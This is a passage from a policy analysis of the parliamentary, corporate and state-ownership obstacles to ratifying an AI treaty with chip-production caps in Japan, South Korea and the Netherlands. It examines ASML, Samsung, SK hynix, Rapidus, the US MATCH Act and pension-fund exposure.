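Japan has gone from a minority government to an overwhelming majority in the lower house. In the February 2026 election the LDP won 316 seats, up from 198, and its partner won 36 (Adnkronos, *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)*, 2026). That is enough to approve a treaty, and the LDP alone has the two-thirds needed to override the upper house on an inspection bill. The opposition could still use up the session's time. Takaichi's popularity is also uncertain. She reshuffled her cabinet in September to revive falling support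 (ABC News, *Takaichi shuffles Japan's Cabinet to revive sagging support, keeps key ministers*, 2026), and any treaty still before the Diet would lapse if there were an early election.

In South Korea the Democratic Party held 161 seats in June 2026 against 110 for the People Power Party, according to The Korea Times' *Six-term lawmaker Cho Jeong-sik elected new Nat'l Assembly speaker* (2026). The party can win a plenary vote alone, but if the foreign affairs committee refused to act, it would need at least 19 votes from outside the party to reach the three-fifths required to force a stalled item onto a timetable. President Lee looks secure for now. His party did well in local elections in June, though ABC News' *1 year in, South Korea's Lee enjoys strong support* (2026) also pointed to a "legal shadow". Courts postponed several criminal trials against him after he took office.

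If no government falls early, the three states have no national parliamentary election scheduled between the Dutch Senate election in spring 2027 and the Korean one in April 2028. That leaves about ten months, enough for a treaty that moved quickly through all three parliaments but not for one that took as long as CETA.

### Did instability stop treaties?

The best test of whether instability blocks ratification would compare how many treaties each parliament approved in stable and unstable years, but the available lists do not allow it. Morijn and van Vugt's Dutch figures stop at the end of 2022, before both recent government collapses. The *Chronological List of Treaties and Other International Agreements Concluded by Japan* for 2024 dates multilateral treaties by when they took effect for Japan, which can be long after the Diet's vote, and includes some agreements that the Diet never approved.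 This section therefore relies on individual treaties and ordinary bills, most of which suggest that instability does not block ratification.

Losing a majority matters much less for a treaty that the opposition supports. In June 2024, when Japan's governing coalition still had a majority in both houses, the Diet approved a treaty with Britain and Italy on developing a fighter jet. The main opposition party voted for it, according to Jiji Press's *国会が次期戦闘機条約承認* (2024). A year later, after the coalition had lost its lower-house majority, the Diet approved an agreement letting Japanese and Philippine forces operate in each other's countries.

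Takaichi's government also governed without an upper-house majority. The Diet passed all 64 government bills in the session that ended in July 2026 (Jiji Press, *Japan PM's Presence at Diet Deliberations Drops Sharply*, 2026). On 1 July, however, the opposition parties boycotted all lower-house business, and the Speaker took the rare step of summoning seven parties for mediation (Central News Agency, *日本朝野對立加劇 眾院議長罕見召集各黨調停*, 2026). The coalition then extended the session by eight days to save its own bill to create a "second capital" (*Shimbun Akahata*, *与党 国会私物化で会期延長*, 2026). The upper house passed that bill by two votes the day before the session ended (*Shimbun Akahata*, *党利党略の「副首都」法成立*, 2026). *Akahata* belongs to the Communist Party, which opposed the bill and called the extension an abuse of the Diet.

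South Korea's Assembly was surprisingly productive during the impeachment crisis, and parties that were fighting over the presidency could evidently still agree on routine legislation. The Asia Business Daily's *72% of Bills in the 22nd National Assembly Passed by Consensus* (2025) counts the bills that the Assembly had handled by July 2025, about a year into its term. Nearly three-quarters had passed with more than 200 votes, which is impossible without the People Power Party. Some 334 bills, or 46.7 percent, had more than 250 votes in favour, compared with 12.5 percent in the previous Assembly.

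Dutch caretaker governments can also get contested laws passed. Rutte's last cabinet fell over asylum, yet three months later the lower house passed a law distributing asylum seekers among municipalities, and the Senate approved it in January 2024. Morijn and van Vugt found no refusals over a span of years that also includes two earlier caretaker periods, in 2012 and 2021.

These examples are weaker evidence about an AI treaty than their number suggests, because most of the Korean bills were probably uncontroversial and the Japanese defence agreements had support outside the government. An AI treaty that capped chip production would be an obvious candidate for a Dutch list of controversial business, so Japan's conspiracy bill, which lapsed at three dissolutions, is a closer parallel. Instability seems to do most damage to a treaty that is already in trouble, because opponents only have to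 delay it until the government falls or the session ends.

A weak government may also choose an agreement that needs no vote. Ishiba's cabinet reached a tariff deal with Washington on 22 July 2025, two days after losing its upper house majority. In September it signed a memorandum promising $550 billion of investment in the United States, without asking the Diet to approve it as a treaty. On chip policy, such a government could similarly avoid a vote by relying on its existing export powers.

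Export controls still moved forward under caretaker and minority governments. The Dutch government published its 2023 rules on ASML's machines a week before Rutte's cabinet fell. The caretaker cabinet let them take effect and then partly revoked one of the company's licences. Schoof's cabinet tightened the rules further while it had full powers. In January 2025, while Ishiba had no lower-house majority, Japan's trade ministry proposed new controls on chip-related exports.

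On 30 September 2025 the Dutch caretaker economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to take a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. He did not need a vote in parliament, where the parties left in the cabinet held only about a fifth of the seats in the lower house. A caretaker cabinet could probably also carry out an AI agreement limited to export licences without a vote, but an agreement that needed factory inspectors and production caps would have to wait for a government that could pass the laws.

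## What chip firms stand to lose or gain, and how they lobby

Even a cabinet with a secure majority might not submit an AI treaty to parliament if the country's largest chip firm objected. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korean exports in 2025. ASML's worldwide income tax bill that year was €2.0 billion, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report.

A treaty could hurt these firms by cutting their sales and servicing in China, by reducing demand for AI chips and the tools that make them, or by restricting research into fabrication. Politicians argue mostly about China, although AI demand is probably now worth more to ASML than its Chinese business.

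### Sales to China

| Firm | Sales to China | Share of the firm's sales | Change since 2023 | Factories in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About €8.9 billion (2026, expected) | About 20% | 26% in 2023, 36% in 2024, 33% in 2025 | None that assembles lithography machines |
| Tokyo Electron | About ¥210 billion (April–June 2025) | 39% | About 44% in the year to March 2024 | Main chip-tool plants are in Japan |
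| Samsung Electronics, all products | 32.3 trillion won (January–June 2024) | About 22% | 17.8 trillion won, or 14%, a year earlier | Xi'an (flash memory), Suzhou (packaging) |
| SK hynix | 8.6 trillion won (January–June 2024) | About 30% | 3.9 trillion won, or 31%, a year earlier | Wuxi (DRAM), Dalian (flash memory), Chongqing (packaging) |

The Korean figures are old and probably overstate China's present share. By the first half of 2025, American customers accounted for about 70 percent of SK hynix's sales, mainly because of AI memory.

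These figures count all sales to China, including sales to companies that aren't Chinese-owned. If ASML delivers a machine to SK hynix's plant in Wuxi, that counts as a sale to China, although the customer is Korean. So does memory that SK hynix sells to a factory in China that assembles phones for an American brand. A rule against supplying Chinese chipmakers would therefore cost each firm less than the table suggests.

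ASML's sales to China are expected to fall by less than the drop in their share of revenue suggests. Caixin Global (2026) reported in January that the company expected China to fall from 33 percent of revenue in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026. But total sales are expected to grow from €32.7 billion to €44–45 billion over the same period, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). Sales to China would therefore fall by less than a fifth, from about €10.8 billion to €8.9 billion.

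Tokyo Electron has also relied on AI to make up for falling sales in China. Its finance director, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected tools for advanced chips to reach nearly 40 percent of sales, enough to offset the Chinese decline (TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025)). Sales in the year to March 2026 were a record ¥2,443.5 billion, but only 0.5 percent more than the year before. The company forecast 33 percent growth for the following half-year, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026). A treaty that capped AI chips would take away the sales that have been replacing those lost in China.

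For Samsung and SK hynix, their factories in China matter at least as much as their customers. By common industry estimates, Samsung makes around 40 percent of its flash memory, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. Both make their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea.

### A worked example

An equipment maker's sales depend more on its customers' growth than on their output. Suppose a memory company replaces 10 worn-out machines a year and buys another 20 to expand. If a treaty froze its output, the company's sales would hold steady, but it would buy only the 10 replacements, cutting its machine orders by two-thirds.

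The midpoint of ASML's forecast for total sales in 2026 is €44.5 billion. Servicing and upgrades are growing by about 50 percent, which implies roughly €12 billion in sales and leaves about €32 billion from machines. About €24 billion of the machine sales come from outside China.

The table compares ASML with an imaginary HBM maker that has total sales of 100, of which 35 are HBM and 15 are other memory sold to China. The percentages lost are assumptions. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

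| Exposure | Assumption | ASML's yearly loss | HBM maker's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and servicing in China | All of it stops | €8.9 billion | 15 |
| Cap on AI computing | Half of machine orders from outside China disappear; HBM sales halve | €12 billion | 17.5 |
| Limits on fabrication research | Sales fall 5% further each year below their expected level | €2.2 billion in year 1; €18 billion in year 10 | 5 in year 1; 40 in year 10 |

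On these assumptions, the cap is initially the most damaging measure for both firms. This result is fairly robust for ASML, because the cap would cost it more than losing the whole Chinese market if just over a third of its machine orders from elsewhere disappeared. For the HBM maker, the losses from the cap and from losing China are closer in size, but it could probably sell some of the memory meant for China to other customers. ASML could not easily resell machines built for customers who no longer wanted them.

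Research limits would hurt chip firms least in the first year. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, so a research freeze could even raise profits for a while. Over a decade, the limits could cause the largest losses, because customers pay a premium for each new generation of machine or memory.

ASML is also committing itself to more growth. With its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) announced that it can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Both increases would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. Some customers have already indicated what they want to buy in 2029 and 2030. Each year of expansion would make a later cap more expensive for the company.

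ASML also has a direct interest in AI development. In 2025 it paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models. A ban on large training runs would reduce the value of that stake.

### How firms reach governments

ASML's best-documented lobbying success concerned where it would expand. In late 2023 the Dutch lower house voted to cut a tax break for skilled foreign workers, and several parties wanted fewer university courses in English. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, warned in January 2024 that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not find enough qualified people in the Netherlands.

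In March the caretaker cabinet promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, under the name Project Beethoven. The next month, ASML agreed to plan a new site there with room for 20,000 workers. The government also later softened the tax change.

A threat to move investment worked because ministers believed it and had the power to respond. Such a threat would be most credible for new sites, because existing factories are harder to move. Wennink kept his access to ministers after he left the company, and in 2025 the economy minister asked him to write a report on Dutch competitiveness.

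Regional politicians helped too. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former finance minister, pressed the national government for the money as mayor of Eindhoven and chair of Brainport, the regional development body. In South Korea, mayors and legislators from chipmaking towns such as Icheon and Pyeongtaek would have similar reasons to speak for SK hynix and Samsung.

Unions are less predictable. Korean chip firms have asked the National Assembly to exempt their researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, and unions fought the proposal. Firms and unions would probably both oppose a treaty that threatened jobs. But treaty supporters could answer the firms' warnings about jobs by pointing to ASML, which announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026, about 4 percent of its workforce, despite strong demand.

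Trade associations let firms lobby without attracting attention to themselves and make it easier to demand restrictions on foreign rivals. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained to the US Commerce Department that its export rules left competitors in allied countries free to sell to China. The association wanted those countries to adopt similar controls.

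### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Dutch ministers had been fighting the bill when they joined the Pax Silica declaration.

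The bill's main targets are deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chipmakers can print finer patterns than the machines produce in one pass by exposing each wafer several times. The process wastes time and chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI processors depend on it. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV the "single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

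The bill would also end ASML's servicing of machines already in China. Most estimates put the lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Critics doubt that the ban would work, because Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, replies that Beijing intends to push ASML out of the market anyway.

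The Dutch cabinet has backed ASML, treating the dispute as a matter of sovereignty. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, and the foreign ministry called measures reaching beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do everything in their power to stop it.

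Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington from 9 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). By then the sponsors had tied the Act to the yearly defence bill. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said the Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, though he expected enough support for further limits on chip technology for China. Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon could also lose sales.

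The dispute over the MATCH Act suggests how The Hague might react to an AI treaty's export clauses. The ministry objects that the act would let another country decide what Dutch firms may sell. A treaty that the Dutch parliament had approved would partly answer that objection, but less so if the MIRI draft's Executive Council had no Dutch member and could refuse individual sales.

### US permits for Korean factories in China

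Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to keep their Chinese factories up to date, because those factories use American tools. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chip equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two firms a one-year exemption. After more lobbying by the firms and the South Korean government, it replaced the exemption in 2023 with "validated end-user" status. This status had no end date and let the firms import approved tools without separate licences.

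In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. Seoul and the firms negotiated again, and in December Washington approved shipments for 2026 under an annual licence. The factories stayed open, but the firms now had to seek permission every year instead of holding it indefinitely.

SK hynix then tried to use investment in the United States as leverage. It sought licences to equip its flash-memory plant in Dalian and argued that more production there would help pay for new plants in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company denied wanting to expand capacity in Dalian, according to Radar Digital's *SK Hynix negotiates licenses in China for US project*. American officials delayed approval of the licences.

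On 4 December 2026 Reuters reported that SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had given up its option to lease the New York site. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, adds that the investment could have reached $100 billion. The New York governor's office blamed the US administration for failing to remove obstacles to the plan.

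The administration was meanwhile threatening Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs unless they made more chips in the United States (Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Korean companies sell more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, but neither that share nor $45 billion was enough to get the Dalian licences in time. The opinion article *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee (2026)) takes the view that their market share puts them in a strong position. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana.

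### Chinese retaliation

China may retaliate against firms that obey Western controls. In 2026 Beijing adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could face an American penalty for servicing a machine and a Chinese one for refusing. Beijing could also restrict more of the raw materials that chipmakers need.

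Chinese retaliation has hit companies that had no part in the original decision. After South Korea agreed to host the THAAD missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of supermarkets owned by Lotte, a Korean conglomerate that had provided the land. Lotte later sold its Chinese stores. When the Dutch economy minister took the power to veto decisions at Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers ran short of simple chips, Honda cut production, and the minister suspended his order in November.

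Other industries may also lobby against chip controls. In 2024 Toyota privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals if Tokyo tightened its restrictions, according to press reports at the time. Japan's trade ministry still proposed new controls in January 2025.

Beijing is also gaining leverage through its own technology. A draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export a wafer-bonding method used to make flash memory. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, explains that the rule could endanger reported agreements for Samsung and SK hynix to use patents from YMTC, a Chinese competitor.

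These risks would depend heavily on China's role in the treaty. If Belfield's plan cut off China's chip supply, China would have strong reason to retaliate. Under the MIRI draft, China would help govern the agreement and would have no obvious reason to punish firms for complying, but it could still use the same tools against a company whose government delayed ratification.

### What lobbying has achieved

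Chip firms and their governments have often narrowed or delayed controls but have rarely reversed them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and ASML has still not shipped one there. The 2023 licensing rules initially left out ASML's older immersion machines, and the company said it expected no material effect on its finances. Chinese customers kept buying the machines that were still allowed, which helps explain why China's share of ASML's sales rose to 36 percent in 2024.

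ASML's older models needed American export permission until 2024, when the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing. ASML said the change would harmonise the process. It apparently preferred Dutch controls to American ones if it had to accept one or the other.

The company gained a great deal from the delay in export controls. Chinese factories are thought to be running more than 300 DUV machines, and many of those machines might not be there if the controls had come earlier or been broader.

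Nvidia has done better than any of the four firms. According to IO+, Washington let it keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia was lobbying the government that wrote the rules, while ASML and SK hynix were asking their own governments to influence Washington. In a ratification debate, ASML would be lobbying the government and parliament making the decision, so it would probably have more influence than its record on American controls suggests.

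The known cases are also incomplete, because outsiders may never hear of a control that a firm persuaded officials to drop before publishing it. However, all these controls came from the United States and its allies. Firms would find it harder to resist a treaty backed by both Washington and Beijing, because they could not escape one power's rules by selling more to the other.

### Would the firms oppose ratification?

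ASML would have reason to oppose a cap on AI computing but might welcome other parts of a treaty that included China. It objects to the MATCH Act on the grounds that restrictions make Chinese rivals develop faster, and a treaty that also limited research in China would meet that objection. In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang 2026, also from *Global Times*), the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang predicts that Chinese lithography equipment will become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If ASML expected the same, it might prefer a smaller market that it still dominated to a larger one with a Chinese competitor.

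That preference would depend on inspectors being able to enforce the research limits in China. If ASML doubted that, it would expect the treaty to stop its own engineers while Chinese engineers continued in secret. ASML would also want the treaty to replace the American controls. The MIRI draft would not require Washington to approve machine sales to China, so ASML could end up with a cap on AI demand and no better access to the Chinese market.

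American rules have restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Scher and colleagues would presume approval for AI chip sales between members, including China. If that presumption also covered HBM, SK hynix and Samsung might recover some Chinese business. The production cap could even help them, since a 20 percent cut in HBM output would increase revenue by 4 percent if it raised prices by 30 percent. But the ban on large training runs would also reduce demand, so prices might well fall.

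How the Executive Council divided the cap among producers would matter just as much. Shares based on past sales would protect SK hynix, which led the HBM market as the AI boom began, and hold back Samsung as it tried to catch up. The two firms might therefore give the South Korean government opposite advice on this clause. Tokyo Electron has less to gain than either, because it sells tools for expanding production, which a cap would make unnecessary, and because the treaty would also preserve the position of its strong competitors.

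Compensation could soften the opposition. Project Beethoven is a precedent for spending public money to keep a chip firm satisfied, but its €2.5 billion over several years is small beside the €12 billion a year that ASML could lose in the example above. Offering the firm a narrower treaty would cost a government less than covering that loss.

ASML would have reason to lobby Dutch negotiators over the annex of covered equipment before the text was final. Listing DUV machines as well as EUV machines could cost the company billions of euros.

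## Governments as owners and funders of chip firms

When ASML warns that a treaty would hurt the Netherlands, a minister can discount the warning because the company has an interest in the outcome. But a government that owns part of a chip firm, or has guaranteed its loans, would lose money under the treaty even if the firm said nothing. The cabinet would have to defend that loss to parliament along with the treaty.

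The size of the loss and the control that ministers get in return depend on the kind of stake.

| Kind of stake | Who bears the loss if the firm shrinks | What control ministers get |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shares | The budget or state fund that bought them | Votes, unless the state agrees to limit them |
| Public pension holdings | Future pensioners, and taxpayers if the state guarantees pensions | Few legitimate ways to use the votes for other policies |
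| Subsidies | Taxpayers, who get less for money already spent | Whatever conditions came with the money |
| Loans and guarantees | The state, if the firm cannot repay | Conditions in the loan contract |
| Special voting rights, such as a "golden share" | Nobody, since the right itself is not an investment | A veto over certain company decisions |
| Dependence on tax and exports | The budget and the wider economy | None |

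### South Korea's pension fund

The National Pension Service (NPS), which invests South Koreans' retirement savings, is one of the largest shareholders in both of the country's memory makers. At the end of 2023 it owned 7.28 percent of Samsung Electronics and 7.98 percent of SK hynix, according to the NPS's *Domestic Equity*. The AI boom then made these holdings far more valuable. The Asia Business Daily's *NPS Sweeps Up This Stock After Selling 960 Billion Won* puts their value at about 33 trillion won at the end of 2024 and 93 trillion a year later.

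In 2026 they kept rising until the summer, but between the end of June and 15 October SK hynix's share price fell by 52 percent and Samsung's by 37 percent. The fund lost 74.2 trillion won on SK hynix and 56.9 trillion on Samsung, as 도 (2026) reported in *국민연금도 '삼전닉스' 폭락 직격탄…3분기 182조 증발*. It lost another 10.9 trillion on SK Square, a holding company that is SK hynix's largest shareholder.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a treaty could cost the fund. Dividing each loss by the fall in the share price suggests that the fund held about 459 million Samsung shares and 53 million SK hynix shares, assuming it neither bought nor sold. At 15 October prices, these holdings were worth about 96 trillion and 67 trillion won, or 164 trillion together. If a cap on memory production cut both share prices by 30 percent, the fund would lose about 49 trillion won, equal to nearly 7 percent of the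 728 trillion won state budget that the National Assembly approved for 2026.

The government would not have to cover that loss in the same year. The loss would be about 3 percent of the NPS's reserves, which stood at 1,664 trillion won at the end of September, so the fund could keep paying pensions. But South Korean law now requires the state to guarantee those pensions, so taxpayers might eventually have to cover part of the loss. Without any treaty, the fund lost more than twice as much on the same two companies in three and a half months. Ministers can blame the market for such a loss, but they would have chosen the treaty themselves.

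Even market losses have caused a political fight. In January the committee that runs Korea's pension fund, which the health and welfare minister chairs, postponed sales of Korean shares needed to bring the portfolio back to target. In May, six days before local elections, it raised the target for Korean shares from 14.9 to 20.8 percent. Critics accuse the government of using pension money to prop up the market before the vote, and the opposition People Power Party wants a special counsel to investigate, according to Jun (2026), in *Korea's pension fund under fire after $152 bil. drop in reserves*. The committee says it was considering how large sales would affect the market. The fund's chairman told the Assembly that rebalancing early in the year would have meant selling 800 billion won of shares a day.

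The fund could not quietly sell its chip shares while diplomats negotiated a treaty to cap production, because sales on that scale would push share prices down. If officials who knew about the talks had ordered the sales, they would also look like insider dealing.

Using the fund's votes to influence Samsung would also be risky. In 2015 the NPS voted for a merger of two Samsung companies that helped the founding family keep control of the group. Courts later sent a former health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, to prison for pressing the fund to support the merger. An arbitration tribunal also ordered South Korea to pay the American investment firm Mason about $32 million under the trade agreement whose arbitration clause had divided the Assembly in 2011.

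### South Korea's exports and chip funds

The wider economy's exposure is larger than the pension fund's. Chips made up 51.8 percent of South Korean exports in November 2026, about twice their share in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Higher prices explain part of the increase. The contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, according to 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. Higher prices could also soften a cap's effect on exports, at least while demand lasted.

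The government is also funding further growth. A National Growth Fund launched in December 2025 aims to provide 150 trillion won over five years for chips, AI and other industries, half of it from public sources. Large chip companies can deduct 20 percent of their investment in new facilities from their tax bill. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Samsung and SK groups were about to announce up to 2,000 trillion won of investment over ten years, as part of President Lee's main industrial strategy. A cap on memory would make many of those planned factories unnecessary, so Lee would be asking the Assembly to approve a treaty that undercut his programme.

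### Japan's investment in Rapidus

The Japanese government has directly funded Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022 that has yet to begin mass production. Rapidus plans to make "2-nanometre" processors, among the most advanced, at a plant in Hokkaido. The yearly ceilings on research support in METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) add up to about 2.35 trillion yen for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, including 631.5 billion for 2026.

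The state had also bought 250 billion yen of Rapidus shares by June 2026. The ministry wants to invest another 400 billion yen by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). It also plans to guarantee some of the company's debt to help it borrow more than 2 trillion yen from private lenders, according to METI's April 2026 briefing on Rapidus. If a treaty kept Rapidus from making AI chips and the company failed, the state could lose its investment and have to repay some of the lenders. Unlike a fall in pension assets, those repayments would require cash from the government.

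Rapidus's timing makes this worse, because the company aims to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and does not expect to generate free cash until about 2031. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council divided a production cap according to past sales, Rapidus would get almost nothing. The draft's limits on fabrication research could also stop the company's work on its next generation of chips, at 1.4 nanometres, which the state is helping to fund. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa has said of the company, "We must ensure its success for the sake of national interest."

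The Japanese government has deliberately limited its control of Rapidus. METI's advisory subcommittee on next-generation chips wanted the company to be able to decide quickly, and feared that under heavy state ownership, politics and diplomacy would make it harder to find customers and funding. It recommended capping the state's votes in normal times at one percentage point above those of the largest private shareholder. It also recommended that in a crisis the state be able to hold two-thirds of the votes, or as close to that as possible, because major shareholder decisions require two-thirds.

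The actual terms are close to this advice. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports that the state normally has 11.5 percent of the votes, but that its June investment lets it hold up to 60 percent if Rapidus gets into financial difficulty. The maximum after the February investment was 40 percent, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. The state also holds a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as dissolving the company or changing its articles.

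A treaty that pushed Rapidus into difficulty could therefore give ministers majority control of it. They could then appoint managers willing to work with inspectors or switch the plant to chips the treaty allowed. The golden share alone would not let them do this, since it only allows the state to block decisions.

### JSR: buying and selling a photoresist maker

JSR is the world's second-largest supplier of photoresist. Asia Times reported that the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation (JIC) announced a 909 billion yen buyout of the company in June 2023. The purchase closed in 2024, and two JIC funds now hold all the voting rights. JIC wanted JSR to invest for the long term without worrying about quarterly results, and to help reorganise the Japanese chip materials industry.

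JIC is now selling JSR. On 9 November 2026 Mitsui Chemicals agreed to buy the company for 1.84 trillion yen including debt, and aims to complete the deal between October 2027 and March 2028. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan will put in 200 billion yen but will exchange its ordinary shares for non-voting ones after the sale is complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *三井化学、JSRを1兆8400億円で買収へ 政投銀と共同出資、27年度下期の完了目指す* (2026). The state would still lose money if JSR did badly, but would have no vote on how the company responded to a treaty.

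A treaty could make the sale of JSR harder to complete if it were signed before the sale closed. Mitsui Chemicals plans to borrow 1.64 trillion yen for the purchase and is counting on growth in chip materials. A cap on AI chips would hurt JSR less than Rapidus, because every kind of chip needs photoresist. Research limits might hurt JSR more, since its American subsidiary Inpria is developing new resists for EUV machines.

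The state's other holdings are less concentrated. According to its *バイアウト投資等に係るJICの取組について* (2026), the Japan Investment Corporation has also invested in Shinko Electric, which makes chip packages. Japan's huge public pension fund keeps about a quarter of its money in Japanese shares, including Tokyo Electron's, but outside managers vote those shares.

### The Netherlands: spending without shares

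The Dutch state owns no shares in ASML. A private foundation has an option to buy a large block of preference shares if someone attempts a hostile takeover, but the government does not control the foundation. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants and teachers, invests in ASML, but ministers do not direct its investments. Buying 1 percent of ASML would cost the state more than the €2.5 billion Beethoven programme.

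About €450 million of that programme is for training chip workers up to 2030, with €80 million a year after that. If a treaty made ASML smaller, the state would still have the houses and roads that Beethoven had paid for around Eindhoven, and other employers could hire the engineers. The state would lose much less of its investment than Japan would if Rapidus failed. The more serious Dutch loss would be tax revenue and jobs.

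The Dutch state took control of Nexperia without owning any of it. The economy minister had a veto over the company's major decisions but gave it up after less than two months. A court case has continued since then. In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes, suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares held by Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, under outside management.

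The dispute continued a year later. In November 2026 the court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and told it to withdraw certain claims in a Chinese court. Wingtech plans to contest the ruling (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, thinks the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

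The MIRI draft would hardly affect Nexperia's simple chips, but a Dutch minister could try powers like those used on Nexperia against a company that moved machines or know-how abroad to escape a treaty. Those powers would not reach a factory in another country, as the halt in exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant showed.

### Does a stake make ratification harder?

In Japan the conflict of interest would be inside one ministry. METI writes the export-control lists, funds Rapidus and would probably draft much of the law for inspecting chip factories. Its officials would be preparing to limit a company whose success they have promised. In South Korea the health ministry oversees the pension fund, while the trade ministry handles export controls. The officials working on chip rules would be less directly responsible for the pension fund's losses, though the president would be responsible for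 both the rules and the losses.

But METI would also have detailed knowledge of Rapidus when it negotiated. The subcommittee told the government to regularly monitor the firm's manufacturing yields, customers, spending and finances. With that information, officials could judge whether a proposed limit would close the plant or only slow its growth. Dutch ministers would depend more on figures from ASML, which would have a strong incentive to stress the damage.

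A stake also makes compensation easier to arrange. Japan could use existing programmes to inject capital into Rapidus or pay it to develop chips for cars and phones. Dutch payments to ASML might need the European Commission's approval as state aid. The Korean pension fund could not legitimately compensate anyone, because its money belongs to future pensioners.

A large stake probably makes a cabinet slower to sign a treaty with a production cap, but better able to carry it out once it has decided to. Rapidus is the clearest case for both claims. A pension holding seems to expose ministers to the political damage while giving them very little control.

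### What export controls show

The record on export controls does not show that states with larger stakes move more slowly, although two events seem to fit that idea. South Korea, which has large pension holdings, stayed out of the January 2023 understanding that Japan and the Netherlands reached with Washington. In December 2024, new American restrictions on foreign-made tools exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands but not from South Korea.

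However, the United States had approached the Netherlands and Japan because they make the most important machines. South Korea makes fewer of them, and its memory firms have large factories in China to protect. Either difference could explain South Korea's position without the pension fund. The Dutch rules also took effect more than a month after Japan's, although the Dutch state had no shares in ASML.

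The timing in Japan is not very informative either. JIC announced its bid for JSR after METI had issued the 2023 equipment rules and four weeks before they took effect, so the purchase did not stop them. But those rules covered machines, not JSR's photoresist. The state bought its first Rapidus shares only in February 2026, after both the 2023 rules and METI's proposals of January 2025.

The US government's deal with Nvidia is more suggestive, because the government now earns money from chip sales to China that it could forbid. But it may have allowed the sales for other reasons and then asked for a share.

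Controls on China are also a poor test of how an owner would treat a production cap. Rapidus loses little from the controls because it has no established Chinese business, and it may even benefit if they hold back Chinese competitors. A cap would reduce the value of the state's shares, and none of the three governments has yet had to decide whether to accept such a loss.

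## Distrust between Japan and South Korea over chip supplies

South Korea's memory makers buy many of their chemicals and machines from Japan. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, the Japanese government made three of those chemicals harder for Korean firms to get. If an AI treaty restricted both countries' chip industries, Korean legislators could reasonably ask what would happen if South Korea accepted the limits first and Japan did not follow.

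### From a court ruling to export licences

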